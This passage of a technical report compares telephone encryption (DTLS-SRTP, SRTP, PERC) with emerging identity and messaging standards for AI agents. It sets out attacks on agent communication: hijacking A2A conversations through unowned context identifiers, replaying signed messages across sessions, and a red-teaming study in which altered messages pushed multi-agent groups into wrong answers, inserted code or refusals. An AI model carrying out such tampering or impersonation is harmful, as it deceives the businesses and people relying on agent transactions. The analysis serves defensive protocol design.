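|---|---|
| Registering an agent | 15.37 seconds, about $0.88 |
| Checking its identity | About 6.5 seconds |
| Testing whether it is ready | About as long as the identity check |
| Comparing the conversation | Under 1 second |
| All the checks together | About 13.5 seconds |

The researchers estimated the cost by running 100 registrations on a test network and applying average Ethereum prices from December 2024 to November 2025, and their arithmetic is sound. Fifteen seconds and 88 cents per registration hardly matter for an agent that a company keeps for a year. But if an agent creates a thousand helpers that each run for a minute, registering them all would cost about $880, and each helper would spend a quarter of that minute waiting to be registered.

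The evidence on scale is more limited. Xu and colleagues ask how to manage the identities of millions of agents, but they tested at most 50 pairs at once. The total time stayed at around 13.5 seconds as the number of pairs rose from one to 50, and completed checks rose from 0.07 to 3.25 per second. At the higher rate, 50 pairs would take about 15 seconds, so there may have been a slight slowdown. Fifty pairs did not overload the system, but the test did not include a centralised system for comparison, so it cannot show that the decentralised design copes better with heavy traffic.

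Waiting for the blockchain and the network took up most of the 6.5 seconds, and the cryptography only a small part. A did:key check avoids the blockchain lookup and should be much faster, but the operator then can't replace a stolen key.

### The standards at the end of 2026

The WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced it. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for all the functions that issue, check and monitor agents' credentials. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still a proposal and may change substantially.

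The draft deliberately invents no new protocol. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, defends this choice in *Assembly Required*, arguing that OAuth, SPIFFE and related tools already work at enormous scale, yet new proposals for agent identity kept starting from nothing. According to the IETF minutes of a June 2026 meeting, Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take on the work but thought the document read like a "shopping list of standards". He asked how WIMSE and OAuth fit together, especially on authorisation, and whether each could be used alone.

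Some items on the list are also unfinished. In July, IETF slides showed the WIMSE document on credential formats in its last call for comments, while the one on signed proof tokens was still an early draft. API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, later noted that none of the group's documents had yet been published as an IETF RFC. Companies can use SPIFFE today, but anyone who builds on the WIMSE formats has to expect changes.

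The OAuth and WIMSE groups met jointly at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, they discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The distinction matters as soon as an agent creates a helper, because the service has to decide whether the helper is a new party or the same party as the agent. Another session covered tracing what agents do on people's behalf. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, first requested a session on this subject in May, and the IETF declined that request in July.

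Flanagan also questions how much identification is desirable. An agent that books a flight may reveal its user's medical condition, budget and plans to attend a job interview. If it shows the same identifier to every service, those services could combine what they know about the person. Using a new identifier for each session would make this harder, but other agents could not recognise an agent they had dealt with before.

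NIST is working on the same questions from the perspective of organisations that deploy agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Its questions for the public included how an enterprise should identify its agents, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That post, published by NIST in August, drew on the responses to warn against shared passwords and static keys. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

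The project's scope leaves out much of what a session between companies needs. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the February paper, notes that the project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that even agencies within the federal government still had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported.

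## Tying an identity to the session's keys

Suppose the buyer's agent receives a genuine statement that a certain agent works for the carrier, and then opens an encrypted connection to whoever answers. Even if the statement and the encryption are both sound, the buyer's agent could send the delivery address to a different company, because nothing yet shows that the agent named in the statement holds the key at the other end of the connection. An attacker can exploit this without forging anything, by presenting a genuine identity with someone else's genuine key and getting the victim to accept them as a pair.

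Telephone engineers closed most of this gap in 2010 with the certificate fingerprint, but only in 2021 did they publish a standard fix for an attack that still worked against it.

### How two phones compare fingerprints

In DTLS-SRTP, each phone sends its fingerprint through the proxies and its certificate straight to the other phone in the handshake. The handshake comes from Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS), a version of TLS for packets that may get lost or arrive out of order. McGrew and Rescorla (2010), in *Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Extension to Establish Keys*, define its messages, and Fischl and colleagues show how they fit into a call from Alice to Bob:

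1. Alice's phone puts the fingerprint of its certificate into the INVITE.
2. Bob's phone contacts Alice's phone directly and lists the SRTP algorithms it accepts.
3. Alice's phone chooses one, sends its certificate and asks for Bob's.
4. Bob's phone hashes Alice's certificate and compares the result with the fingerprint in the INVITE. It sends its own certificate, its half of the key exchange and a signature made with its private key.
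5. Each phone sends a "Finished" message, an authentication tag over the whole handshake. If anyone has altered an earlier message, the tags will not match.
6. When Bob picks up, his phone sends an OK that contains his fingerprint. Alice's phone compares it with the certificate it received in step 4.

If either comparison fails, the phone must end the media session immediately. Bob's phone can start sending audio after step 5, so Alice may briefly hear audio from a source her phone has not yet verified. Fischl and colleagues accept this because waiting for the OK would delay the call.

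A certificate is public, so Mallory can present a copy of Bob's, but she cannot produce the signature in step 4 without his private key, and the handshake fails. If the handshake succeeds, each phone computes the SRTP keys from the secret they now share, so the keys never travel over the network. McGrew and Rescorla's standard AES profiles use a 128-bit master key and a 112-bit salt (an extra value mixed into the key calculation) for each direction, or 480 bits in total.

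### What the comparison assumes about signalling

Mallory can defeat the comparison if she can change the signalling. She replaces the fingerprints that Alice and Bob send each other with her own. SDP also carries the network addresses for the audio, so she can direct both phones to her machine and run a separate handshake with each. Both comparisons then succeed, and she hears the whole call.

The signalling therefore needs integrity, meaning that the receiver can tell whether anyone has changed the fingerprint. It doesn't need secrecy, because nobody can use a fingerprint to decrypt anything. An older method sent the SRTP keys themselves in the signalling, which forced callers to trust every proxy that could read them.

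Fischl and colleagues get this integrity from SIP Identity. Alice's proxy signs the INVITE with the fingerprint inside, and later proxies cannot change it without breaking the signature. SIP Identity cannot sign a response, however, so Bob's phone has to follow its OK with a signed request that repeats his fingerprint, which adds a round trip. Without that request, an attacker on the signalling path can change Bob's fingerprint and try to intercept the call. Bob's phone would detect this, because the attacker's certificate would not match Alice's signed fingerprint, but Alice could not tell who was on the other end of her encrypted call.

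Other networks rely on hop-by-hop protection, despite its weakness against a malicious proxy. *Comedia over TLS in SDP* (Lennox and Holmberg, 2017) accepts it as sufficient because networks were most likely to deploy it. Signatures can also break without an attack, because some networks route SIP messages through devices that rewrite parts of them for ordinary reasons. Bob's phone cannot tell such a device from an attacker, so it must not show the call as secure with the claimed caller. A relay that translates between agent protocols would probably break signed messages in the same way.

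### Norma, Mallory and Patsy

A signature over a fingerprint shows who presented the fingerprint, but not that they hold the matching private key. *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on Uses of TLS with the Session Description Protocol* (Thomson and Rescorla, 2021) describes how an attacker, Mallory, can exploit this against two victims, Norma and Patsy.

Mallory first obtains Patsy's fingerprint, perhaps from an earlier call. She asks an identity provider to sign an identity assertion linking her own name to that fingerprint. The provider signs it because neither SIP nor WebRTC requires it to check that she controls the key. Mallory then offers Norma a call with herself, using this assertion, and offers Patsy a call with Norma, using Norma's real assertion. She gives each phone the other's network address, and the two phones carry out the handshake with each other.

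Norma's phone receives Patsy's certificate, which matches the fingerprint in Mallory's assertion, so it displays Mallory's name. Patsy's phone correctly displays Norma's name. With a false assertion for each victim, Mallory could make both think they were talking to her.

Mallory cannot read the media, even if the packets cross her machine. She has neither victim's private key and took no part in the key exchange, so only Norma's and Patsy's phones can compute the SRTP keys.

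The confusion still does harm, because Norma may tell Patsy something meant for Mallory, or Patsy may misunderstand what she hears. Suppose the same attack targets the buyer's agent, which has orders with both the supplier and a firm Mallory runs. The agent sends a message meant for Mallory's firm, cancelling all outstanding orders, but it reaches the supplier. The supplier's agent correctly identifies the buyer as the sender and cancels an order the buyer wanted.

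Thomson and Rescorla also describe a version of the attack that needs no identity assertions and does not alter the honest parties' signalling. Norma calls Mallory and Patsy at almost the same moment, using the same certificate for both calls. Mallory answers with Patsy's fingerprint as her own. She then forwards Norma's handshake packets to Patsy, whose phone treats them as part of Norma's call to Patsy. Norma again thinks she is talking to Mallory.

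| | With identity assertions | With fingerprints alone |
|---|---|---|
| What Mallory does with Patsy's fingerprint | Gets a provider to link it to her own name | Puts it in her own SDP |
| What she controls in the published example | The signalling | The media path between Norma and Patsy |
| What Norma has to do | Agree to a call with Mallory | Start both calls almost simultaneously, with one certificate |
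| Repair | A hash of the identity assertion | A session identifier |

### The two repairs and their limits

Both repairs put information from the signalling into the handshake, where the Finished messages protect it. In the first, each phone includes a SHA-256 hash of its own identity assertion:

external_id_hash = SHA-256(identity assertion)

The other phone hashes the assertion it received in signalling and compares the two values. Patsy's phone would send the hash of Patsy's assertion, or an empty value if she had none, but Norma's phone would compute the hash of Mallory's. The values differ, so Norma's phone ends the handshake. The check works even if Mallory can rewrite the signalling.

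The other repair gives each session a unique identifier. A phone puts the identifier in its SDP and repeats it in the handshake. When Mallory forwards Norma's packets to Patsy, they contain the identifier for Norma's call with Mallory. Patsy's phone rejects them because that identifier doesn't match the one for her own call. This repair fails if Mallory can change the identifiers in signalling. Thomson and Rescorla require phones to use both repairs to stop both attacks.

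Older software supports neither repair, and a phone may still accept a connection when the other side leaves out the new fields. Norma's protection therefore depends partly on how recent Patsy's software is. The repairs can also break legitimate calls in which a server connects two devices, since this looks much like Mallory's attack. Such a server has to leave the fingerprints, session identifiers and identity assertions unchanged.

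Thomson and Rescorla consider these attacks difficult. If the signalling is intact, Mallory can change only her own offers and answers, and each victim must be willing to take the call. In the version with fingerprints alone, she must also forward some packets, drop others and block any message from Norma that would abandon the call with Patsy. They call these conditions "somewhat implausible". They consider the version with identity assertions more feasible because it assumes an attacker who can already read and change signalling.

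Some of the conditions are more likely to hold for agents. A person rarely places two calls at the same instant, but a busy agent may open many sessions at once with one long-lived key, and a relay is already on the path between the parties. An agent protocol that copied the 2010 fingerprint check without the 2021 repairs would be more exposed than the telephone system was.

Key continuity might reveal the attack, depending on how the phone stores its records. If the phone looks up the key, it finds that the key belongs to Patsy. If it looks up the name, it may report only that Mallory seems to have a new device, which few people would find alarming.

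Neither repair stops Mallory from holding two real sessions, one with each victim, and copying the content from one to the other. The check also covers only the connection it runs on. One signalling session can set up several connections, and Mallory might answer some herself while connecting the victims to each other on others. Thomson and Rescorla therefore forbid software from using sensitive information from one connection on another just because the same signalling set up both.

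### What A2A leaves unbound

On the web, a TLS connection usually authenticates only the server, and the client identifies itself with a token that a thief could reuse. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS for agents, in which both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys.

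Mutual TLS protects one connection, but an A2A conversation can continue over several. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined version 1.0 of the A2A specification and found that the context identifier, which groups messages into a conversation, has no recorded owner. If a rival buyer with its own valid login to the supplier's agent learns the first buyer's context identifier, it can send a task with that identifier. The server may then answer from the first buyer's history, including a price the first buyer has accepted. The rival's message also stays in the conversation and can distort later answers.

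The rival has to learn the identifier first, and a careful operator could check ownership even though A2A doesn't require it. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification, not running servers, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown. Their evidence for the gap itself is stronger, because the attack succeeded in a machine-checked model that included A2A's existing protections, and failed only once they gave each context an owner. They have reported the problem to the A2A project.

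They also found that A2A establishes identity separately on each connection and does not pass it along a chain of agents. If the carrier's agent gives work to a route planner whose own helper needs a login, the request for that login travels back up the chain. The buyer then receives what looks like a request from the carrier's agent, with no reliable record of which agent needs the login or why.

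### One key for the name and the session

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes binding an agent's name, its place in a session and its messages to a single key. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (draft-chapman-a2a-mls), dated 1 August 2026 and due to expire on 2 February 2027. No IETF working group has adopted it. Its only implementation, the open-source project Atom, runs on a small public network.

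The agents send their messages over A2A but encrypt them inside an MLS session. An agent that accepts invitations publishes a KeyPackage, a file that contains its MLS credential and the public key with which others verify its MLS signatures. The credential gives the agent's did:key, a name made from a public key. Chapman requires that key to be the agent's MLS signature key. Before adding the agent, the other side extracts the 32-byte key from the did:key and compares it with the signature key. It must reject the KeyPackage if they differ.

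Without this rule, Mallory could publish a KeyPackage with the supplier's did:key as its name and her own signature key. The buyer's software would verify her messages with her key and attribute them to the supplier. In the attack on Norma, Mallory instead put her own name on Patsy's key. A did:key prevents that too, because anyone who claims Patsy's key also claims Patsy's name.

The problem could return when somebody links the did:key to a company. If an issuer signed a credential assigning Patsy's did:key to Mallory's firm without making the firm prove it held the key, the buyer could be misled just as Norma was. Chapman leaves the link between keys and legal identities to other systems.

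The buyer also needs to know which did:key to expect. If the invitation contains one, the buyer's software must check that the KeyPackage has the same did:key. Otherwise, whoever controls the address in the invitation could substitute their own. The invitation therefore has much the same role as signalling in a phone call and needs protection from tampering.

### Checking who sent a signed message

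Each message also has its own signature. Chapman puts the content in a Governed Object, a signed package that contains the issuer's did:key, a unique identifier, the time, the data and the purpose for which the recipient may use the data. The signature remains valid after the session ends, so the buyer can later prove what the supplier promised. It also remains valid if someone other than the supplier sends the package.

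Suppose the supplier's agent signs the message "Ready for collection on Tuesday at 9" in a separate session with the carrier, about another customer's order. The carrier's agent cannot sign a new message as the supplier, but it can decrypt this one and send the signed package into the session with the buyer. The buyer's software finds that the supplier's signature is valid and the message has not expired. The check for repeated messages also passes, because the buyer has never received that message's identifier before. The buyer now expects its own goods to leave on Tuesday.

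Chapman's remedy is to compare the issuer named in the package with the group member that MLS identifies as the sender. Here the supplier issued the package and the carrier sent it, so the buyer's software must reject it. The comparison is necessary because the package has no field for a recipient or session. The comparison also prevents an honest carrier from forwarding the supplier's signed statement in this form.

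Chapman calls the check essential and "easily omitted". Atom originally lacked both this check and the comparison of keys, and Chapman found several such omissions only while writing the specification. Atom has passed tests between separate processes, including one with three agents, but the MLS tests used Atom's own code throughout. Two copies of the same program can implement the draft incorrectly in the same way and still communicate, so an independent implementation would be a better test. Chapman reports one mistake of this sort, in which Atom's documentation described a message in a form that the software never sent.

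### What a stolen key costs

Using a single key prevents one kind of impersonation but makes theft more serious. A thief who copies the key can join sessions as the agent and sign messages in its name, and the issuer check will not detect the thief because the issuer and the sender match. Chapman deliberately accepts this tradeoff and recommends storage that never releases the key.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system of this general kind that protects the session as well as the key, and reports four attacks on those protections, each run 20 times: replaying a used handshake, altering an encrypted token, changing the recorded user after the session had started, and signing more often than a quota allowed. All 80 attempts failed. Repeating a fixed attack adds little evidence, so the result is closer to four successful defences than to 80. The quota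 is still useful because it limits how much a hijacked agent can sign.

The rule that the two keys must be equal also ties the draft to Ed25519, the signature scheme behind these did:key names. Ed25519 does not resist quantum computers, and Budzyn and colleagues want agent protocols to be able to switch to algorithms that do. For other schemes, Chapman would have the agent sign its MLS key with its identity key, but the draft does not yet define a format for this proof.

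### SLIM's names

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) makes the binding optional. SLIM is a proposal by four Cisco engineers for a network that carries A2A and MCP messages, and its November 2026 version is an Internet-Draft. Each agent has a four-part name, such as `carrier/freight/quotes/` followed by an identifier derived from the agent's authenticated identity. Relays use this name to route messages.

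Muscariello and colleagues specify that the identifier is for routing and is "not proof of identity". If the operator turns on identity binding, the software must verify the other agent's identity and check that it matches the advertised name. MLS encryption is a separate option. An operator who turns on only MLS can keep the relays from reading a price, but SLIM won't check that the agent using the carrier's name is entitled to use it, and the name looks the same with or without that check.

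## Encrypting messages and control traffic

After a handshake such as DTLS-SRTP gives two phones shared master keys, the phones must protect every packet, and each may send 50 a second. Because some packets go missing, the receiver must be able to decrypt each one without the others. Agents send fewer messages, but those messages vary more in length and have longer-lasting effects, so they need some protections that speech does not.

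### One packet from Alice to Bob

*The Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP)* (Baugher, McGrew and colleagues, 2004) has each phone compute session keys from the master key before the first packet. A function built on the AES cipher takes the master key, its salt and a label, and gives a different result for each label. Three of the results are an encryption key, an authentication key and a salt for the audio, and the other three are the equivalents for the control reports. Someone who discovers one session key cannot compute the others from it, but the master key reveals them all.

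Alice's phone then prepares each packet:

1. It computes the packet's index, a number that never repeats under the same key. The RTP header has room for only a 16-bit sequence number, which returns to 0 after 65,535. The phone therefore counts these returns in a 32-bit rollover counter, and the index is 65,536 × rollover counter + sequence number.
2. It encrypts the audio. AES turns the encryption key, the salt, the index and the stream's source identifier into a keystream, a string of random-looking bits. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the phone flips the matching bit of audio. The result is exactly as long as the original.
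3. It computes an authentication tag over the header, the encrypted audio and the rollover counter. The default method, HMAC-SHA1, gives a longer value, of which the phone keeps the first 80 bits.

Bob's phone reverses the process:

1. It works out the index. The packet contains the sequence number but not the rollover counter, so the phone tries its own counter, one lower and one higher, and picks the index closest to the highest it has received. If that was 65,530 and the next packet has sequence number 3, the index must be 65,539.
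2. It looks for the index in a list of packets it has recently accepted, and discards the packet if it finds a match. The list must cover at least the last 64 packets, or 1.28 seconds of speech at 50 packets a second. The phone also discards anything older than the list covers.
3. It recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the two differ.
4. It decrypts the audio by flipping the same bits back, then updates its counter and its list.

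The updates come last so that a forged packet cannot disturb the counter.

The index must not repeat, because a repeated index means two packets are encrypted with the same keystream. Anyone who combines those packets cancels out the keystream and is left with a mixture of the two originals, which is often enough to recover both. American codebreakers in the VENONA project read Soviet messages because of this kind of mistake. Without the rollover counter, a long phone call would reuse the keystream every time the sequence number started again.

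### The numbers for a phone call

G.711, the traditional telephone codec, records 8,000 one-byte samples a second, so 20 milliseconds of speech take up 160 bytes. The RTP header adds 12 bytes, the default authentication tag adds 10, and encryption adds none, for a total of 182 before the network adds its own headers. At 50 packets a second, that is 72.8 kilobits a second, compared with 68.8 without the tag, so authentication adds about 6%.

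At 50 packets per second, the sequence number returns to its starting point after 65,536 ÷ 50 = 1,311 seconds, or just under 22 minutes. The first rollover usually comes sooner, because RTP starts the sequence at a random number. Bob's phone would get the rollover count wrong only if about 32,768 packets in a row went missing, or nearly 11 minutes of audio. The 48-bit index would take about 178,000 years to run out.

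Later documents offer other tag lengths. *AES-GCM for SRTP* (McGrew and Igoe, 2015) defines a faster method that combines encryption and authentication but requires a full 16-byte tag, which makes the packet 188 bytes. In *GCM-SST Authenticated Encryption in the Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP)*, an individual Internet-Draft from July, Westerlund and Preuß Mattsson (2026) propose tags as short as 6 bytes, which would make the packet 178 bytes. They point out that audio packets are small and numerous, so a few bytes on each add up. Both are alternatives to the 10-byte tag, which remains the default.

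The safe minimum length of an authentication tag depends on what one forged packet can do. The SRTP standard, by Baugher and colleagues, allows 4-byte tags where bandwidth is very scarce. An attacker guessing such a tag succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. At 50 attempts a second, she would control 20 milliseconds of sound every 994 days, which nobody on the call would notice. This reasoning fails for agents, because one forged message could place an order. The standard also rules out weak authentication wherever the receiver uses the data to decide where to forward something or whom to give access.

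Encryption without a tag would be worse still for agents. An attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even if she doesn't know the key. She can do little with this against live speech, because she rarely knows exactly what the audio contains, but agents' messages often follow a fixed format. If the carrier's agent quoted $100 in a message encrypted this way, an attacker who knew where the price appeared could change it to $900, because the characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit. Baugher and colleagues recommend the tag for audio but do not require it, and they require software to support a "null" cipher that leaves the audio readable. An operator therefore has to check which protections a call uses.

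### What an eavesdropper can still read

SRTP leaves the RTP header unencrypted so that networks can compress it. An eavesdropper can see the type of codec, the source identifier, the timestamp and the sequence number, though the tag prevents her from changing them unnoticed. She can also see the size of the audio in each packet. With G.711 she learns little from this because every packet is the same size, but other codecs produce packets whose size varies with the sound.

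Some headers also include the loudness of each packet, or a list of the people whose voices a mixer has combined, which can show who spoke and when in an otherwise encrypted conference. The IETF published a way to encrypt the optional parts of the header in 2013, but few products adopted it, and one of the most popular implementations had a serious bug in that code for five years before anyone found it. In 2023, Uberti, Jennings and Murillo defined a simpler method in *Completely Encrypting RTP Header Extensions and Contributing Sources* that also hides the list of speakers. It still leaves the header's 12 fixed bytes readable, partly because the receiver needs the sequence number and source identifier to decrypt the packet. Uberti and colleagues say that anyone who needs to hide those bytes too should probably use another protocol.

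### Control reports in a call

Secure RTCP (SRTCP) protects the reports that phones exchange during a call. Baugher and colleagues make authentication mandatory because these reports control the call and include the BYE packet that a participant sends to leave. Encryption is optional, and a one-bit flag in each packet shows whether the sender used it.

SRTCP writes its 31-bit index into the packet, so the receiver doesn't have to estimate it. The index and a flag take 4 bytes and the tag takes at least 10, which adds at least 14 bytes to each report. Reports are much rarer than audio packets, so the extra bytes hardly matter. Westerlund and Preuß Mattsson's proposal likewise gives reports a 12-byte tag even when the audio tag is only 6 bytes. Both designs use more bytes to authenticate a control message than to authenticate an audio packet.

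### Relays and agent messages

Agents usually send their messages over TLS, which protects each link separately, so every machine where a TLS connection ends can read the content. Chapman lists gateways, brokers, hosting providers and the platforms that run the agents as places where this can happen.

The MLS encryption in Chapman's proposal hides message content from all relays. Whoever runs a relay can still see which machines are communicating, how large each message is and when it passes, and Chapman adds no defence against traffic analysis. This information reveals more about agents than about a G.711 call, which sends packets of the same size at a steady rate. If the buyer's agent exchanges short messages with five carriers and then a long series with only one, the relay's operator can guess which carrier won the order.

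When the group's membership changes, a relay that can read A2A messages can also identify the group's members, though it can't read what they say. Chapman sends each membership change as a public MLS message, which the sender signs but does not encrypt. The message that admits a new agent also contains the existing members' public keys, outside the encrypted content.

End-to-end encryption also gives little protection against a platform that runs one of the agents. The agent has to decrypt a message before its model can process it, and it does so on a machine the platform controls.

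### A signed message that expires

Chapman's signed message, the Governed Object, adds protections that still apply after decryption.

| | SRTP packet | Chapman's signed message |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of origin | A tag made with a shared key | A signature made with a private key |
| Who can check it | Anyone who holds the session key | Anyone who has the message |
| How the receiver recognises a copy | By the packet's index | By the signer and the message's identifier |
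| When it is too old | When it falls behind the list of recent packets | When its expiry time passes |

The signature matters most in a dispute. Suppose the supplier denies promising the goods for Tuesday. In a two-party session protected only by tags, the buyer can produce the message and a valid tag, but the buyer holds the same key and could have made both. A signature is much better evidence because only the supplier's private key can produce it. An arbitrator can check it years later using the did:key in the message, even if the supplier's service no longer exists. The arbitrator would still need to establish who held the private key.

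The sender can set a lifetime in seconds, an expiry date or both, and the earlier limit applies. If a message has no limit, the receiver should apply its own. Atom, the draft's only implementation, originally used the date whenever there was one, so a message with a lifetime of a minute and a date years away would stay valid for years. Chapman found the mistake by running tests written from the specification instead of from the code.

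To reject repeated messages, the receiver records the signer and identifier of each message it accepts. It needs to keep each record only for the longest message lifetime it allows, because older messages fail the expiry check. These records do not help the receiver detect a duplicate order that the buyer's software has signed again under a new identifier, for instance because the first attempt seemed to fail.

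This record is still necessary with MLS. The IETF's architecture document for MLS warns that the protocol offers no protection against replay by insiders, and an admitted agent can always decrypt a signed message and encrypt it again.

Chapman requires the receiver to check, in order, the message's structure, the signature, the match between signer and sender, the expiry time, the record of earlier messages and the stated purpose. The receiver keeps its own list of acceptable purposes. The carrier's agent might accept proposals for a collection time but reject a request to place a hold on a payment, even if the signature is valid. However, the cryptography cannot make a receiver respect the purpose. If the carrier uses the buyer's address for advertising, the signed message serves only as evidence of what the carrier had permission to do.

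Expiry is especially useful for agents that are not always running. *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a companion proposal, covers agents that sleep to save money or stop outside business hours. A quote that was valid when it arrived at night may have expired by the time the buyer's agent wakes up, so the agent has to run the checks again before it acts.

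SRTP has no equivalent because its designers had little reason to provide one. Audio that arrives late is useless, so it needs no expiry date. Baugher and colleagues considered using signatures to show who is speaking in a group, but left them out because of the bandwidth and processing they need. The 64-byte signatures in Chapman's proposal would make every G.711 packet 37% larger, at 50 packets a second. Signatures also leave lasting evidence, which a company may not always want. A buyer with a signed quote can prove to rival carriers exactly what price it was offered.

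### Control messages between agents

An attacker who cannot read the agents' messages may still do damage by forging or replaying the ones that control the session. A false cancellation stops work that the buyer wanted, and a false "completed" status may lead it to pay too early. If the attacker records the carrier's "leave" message and replays it after the carrier has rejoined, the other agents may stop sending the carrier updates. A false acknowledgement makes the sender believe that a lost order has arrived.

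Chapman's encryption protects only what the agents put inside A2A messages. It doesn't cover A2A's request to cancel a task, which is a separate operation with no such content. A relay where the TLS connection ends can read that request and may be able to forge one.

SLIM has its own control messages for finding agents, joining, leaving, changing the group and acknowledging delivery. Every message has a header with the source and destination names. Muscariello and colleagues let neighbouring relays agree on a key for each link, and a relay that has one must use it to check the header for changes before accepting or forwarding a message. This stops an outsider from altering headers between two relays, but a dishonest relay can still alter them because it holds the keys for its own links. In SRTP, the sender's tag protects the header all the way to the receiver.

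Muscariello and colleagues also require software to reject repeated control messages, but only if the operator has turned on replay protection. When MLS is also on, they promise end-to-end protection for application content but not control messages. An operator could therefore encrypt every price in SLIM and still accept an old "leave" message as new. SRTCP only recommends replay protection, but it always requires authentication.

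### The Agent-in-the-Middle study

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm an attacker could do by changing the messages that reach a single agent in a group. The attacker knew the group's task but not how its agents were organised, and could not interfere with the other agents, their tools or the rest of their traffic.

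The researchers built groups of agents with two toolkits, AutoGen and Camel, and gave them multiple-choice questions in biology and physics as well as short programming problems. The attacker tried to make the group alter its answers in a set way, add an unwanted function to its code, or refuse the task. These are the ranges of success across both toolkits:

| Structure of the group | Altered answers | Unwanted code | Refusal |
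|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: three agents, each passing its work to the next | 77–93% | 95–99% | 85–99% |
| Tree: four agents report to two others, who decide | 41–52% | 90–95% | 70–94% |
| Complete: three agents who all talk to each other | 44–73% | 92–96% | 75–97% |
| Random: four agents with changing links | 41–61% | 73–83% | 64–96% |

The paper's tables differ on a few figures. In the largest discrepancy, one table lists Camel's results for altered biology answers as 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete group, and another reverses them, so the true upper limit for trees may be 68%.

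Chains did worst on altered answers, probably because agents further along had no one to check the answers with. Discussion helped less than the table suggests, though, because the attacker in the complete groups targeted the second agent to speak. When the target was the third and last speaker, the attack's success rate on altered biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% with AutoGen. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and He and colleagues found that groups with stronger models resisted better, so the rates may be lower today.

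He and colleagues did not test any encryption. What it would stop depends on how the attacker gained access to the messages:

| Position of the attacker | TLS on each link | Authenticated end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| On the network between two machines | Stops the changes | Stops the changes |
| At a relay that can read the messages | Does not help | Stops the changes |
| On the machine that runs the agent | Does not help | Does not help |
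| Inside the group, as an admitted agent | Does not help | Does not help |

The study is mainly about the first position, since He and colleagues consider agents on separate servers and an attacker who taps the network between them. Properly configured TLS would prevent that attack, so the high success rates do not apply to agents that already use it, unless a relay is dishonest. Encryption would also prevent the forced refusals, but an attacker on the path could still stop the work by blocking messages. Toolkits like AutoGen often run all the agents in one program, where messages never cross a network, and an attacker who can change messages there can probably also access the keys.

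The only attacks that failed completely did so even though the messages weren't encrypted. He and colleagues also tested two systems in which agents with different jobs write software together. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases against the chief technology officer and the programmer, but never against the chief executive or the chief product officer. He and colleagues credit ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and the expected output of each phase. The rules probably did help. Those two agents also take no part in writing the code, but neither does MetaGPT's product manager, and attacks on it succeeded at least 90% of the time. Similar rules might also limit the harm from an admitted agent that lies under its own name, which encryption cannot do.

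## Deciding who holds the keys in a conference

When more than two people on a call share a key, an authentication tag no longer identifies the sender. If each phone shares keys only with a server, the server can decrypt the call. Every pair could set up its own keys instead, but ten people would then need 45 handshakes, and each phone would have to encrypt and send its audio nine times. VoIP engineers have mostly looked for methods that need less computation and bandwidth.

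### A server that decrypts everything

Ordinarily, every phone in a conference has its own DTLS-SRTP link to a server. The server decrypts each speaker's audio, mixes it with other voices or leaves it unmixed, and encrypts it again for each listener. Some engineers proposed that the server encrypt once, with a key shared by all listeners. Fischl and colleagues explain that DTLS-SRTP rules this out because each handshake produces fresh keys that neither side fully controls. They also report the counterargument that encryption takes the server little work compared with processing the audio.

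When the conference server holds the keys, whoever runs it can record or alter the whole call, but the server can also stop participants from impersonating each other. *Options for Securing RTP Sessions* (Westerlund and Perkins, 2014) explains that the server, or mixer, commonly authenticates each participant on a separate link. Carol cannot speak as Bob because she lacks the keys to his link. Alice has to trust the server to enforce this, because the authentication tags let her verify only that a packet came from the server.

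### Separating the relay from the keys

Jones, Benham and Groves (2021), in *A Solution Framework for Private Media in Privacy-Enhanced RTP Conferencing (PERC)*, describe a design for people who want to use a cloud company's servers without letting that company listen. PERC divides the server's work between a media distributor, which forwards the packets, and a key distributor, which decides who gets the keys. Jones and colleagues call the media distributor "untrusted" only in the sense that it has no keys to the audio. They still rely on it to deliver the packets.

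Each packet has two layers of encryption. The inner layer protects the audio from the sender to the listeners. The outer layer covers a single hop, so the media distributor can check where a packet came from and change a few header fields. The distributor can't mix the voices because it can't decrypt the audio, so it forwards separate streams, often only those of the people who are speaking.

| Key | Participants | Media distributor | Key distributor |
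|---|---|---|---|
| Outer key for one participant's link | That participant only | Yes | Yes |
| Group key, which protects the inner keys | All | No | Yes |
| Inner key for one sender's audio | All | No | Not directly, but it can decrypt a copy |

A phone can choose its own inner key without telling the key distributor, but it encrypts that key with the group key, which the key distributor supplied, before sending it to the other phones. Anyone with both the group key and the packets can therefore decrypt the conference, even from a recording made years earlier. Jones and colleagues advise the key distributor's operator to destroy old keys once nobody needs them.

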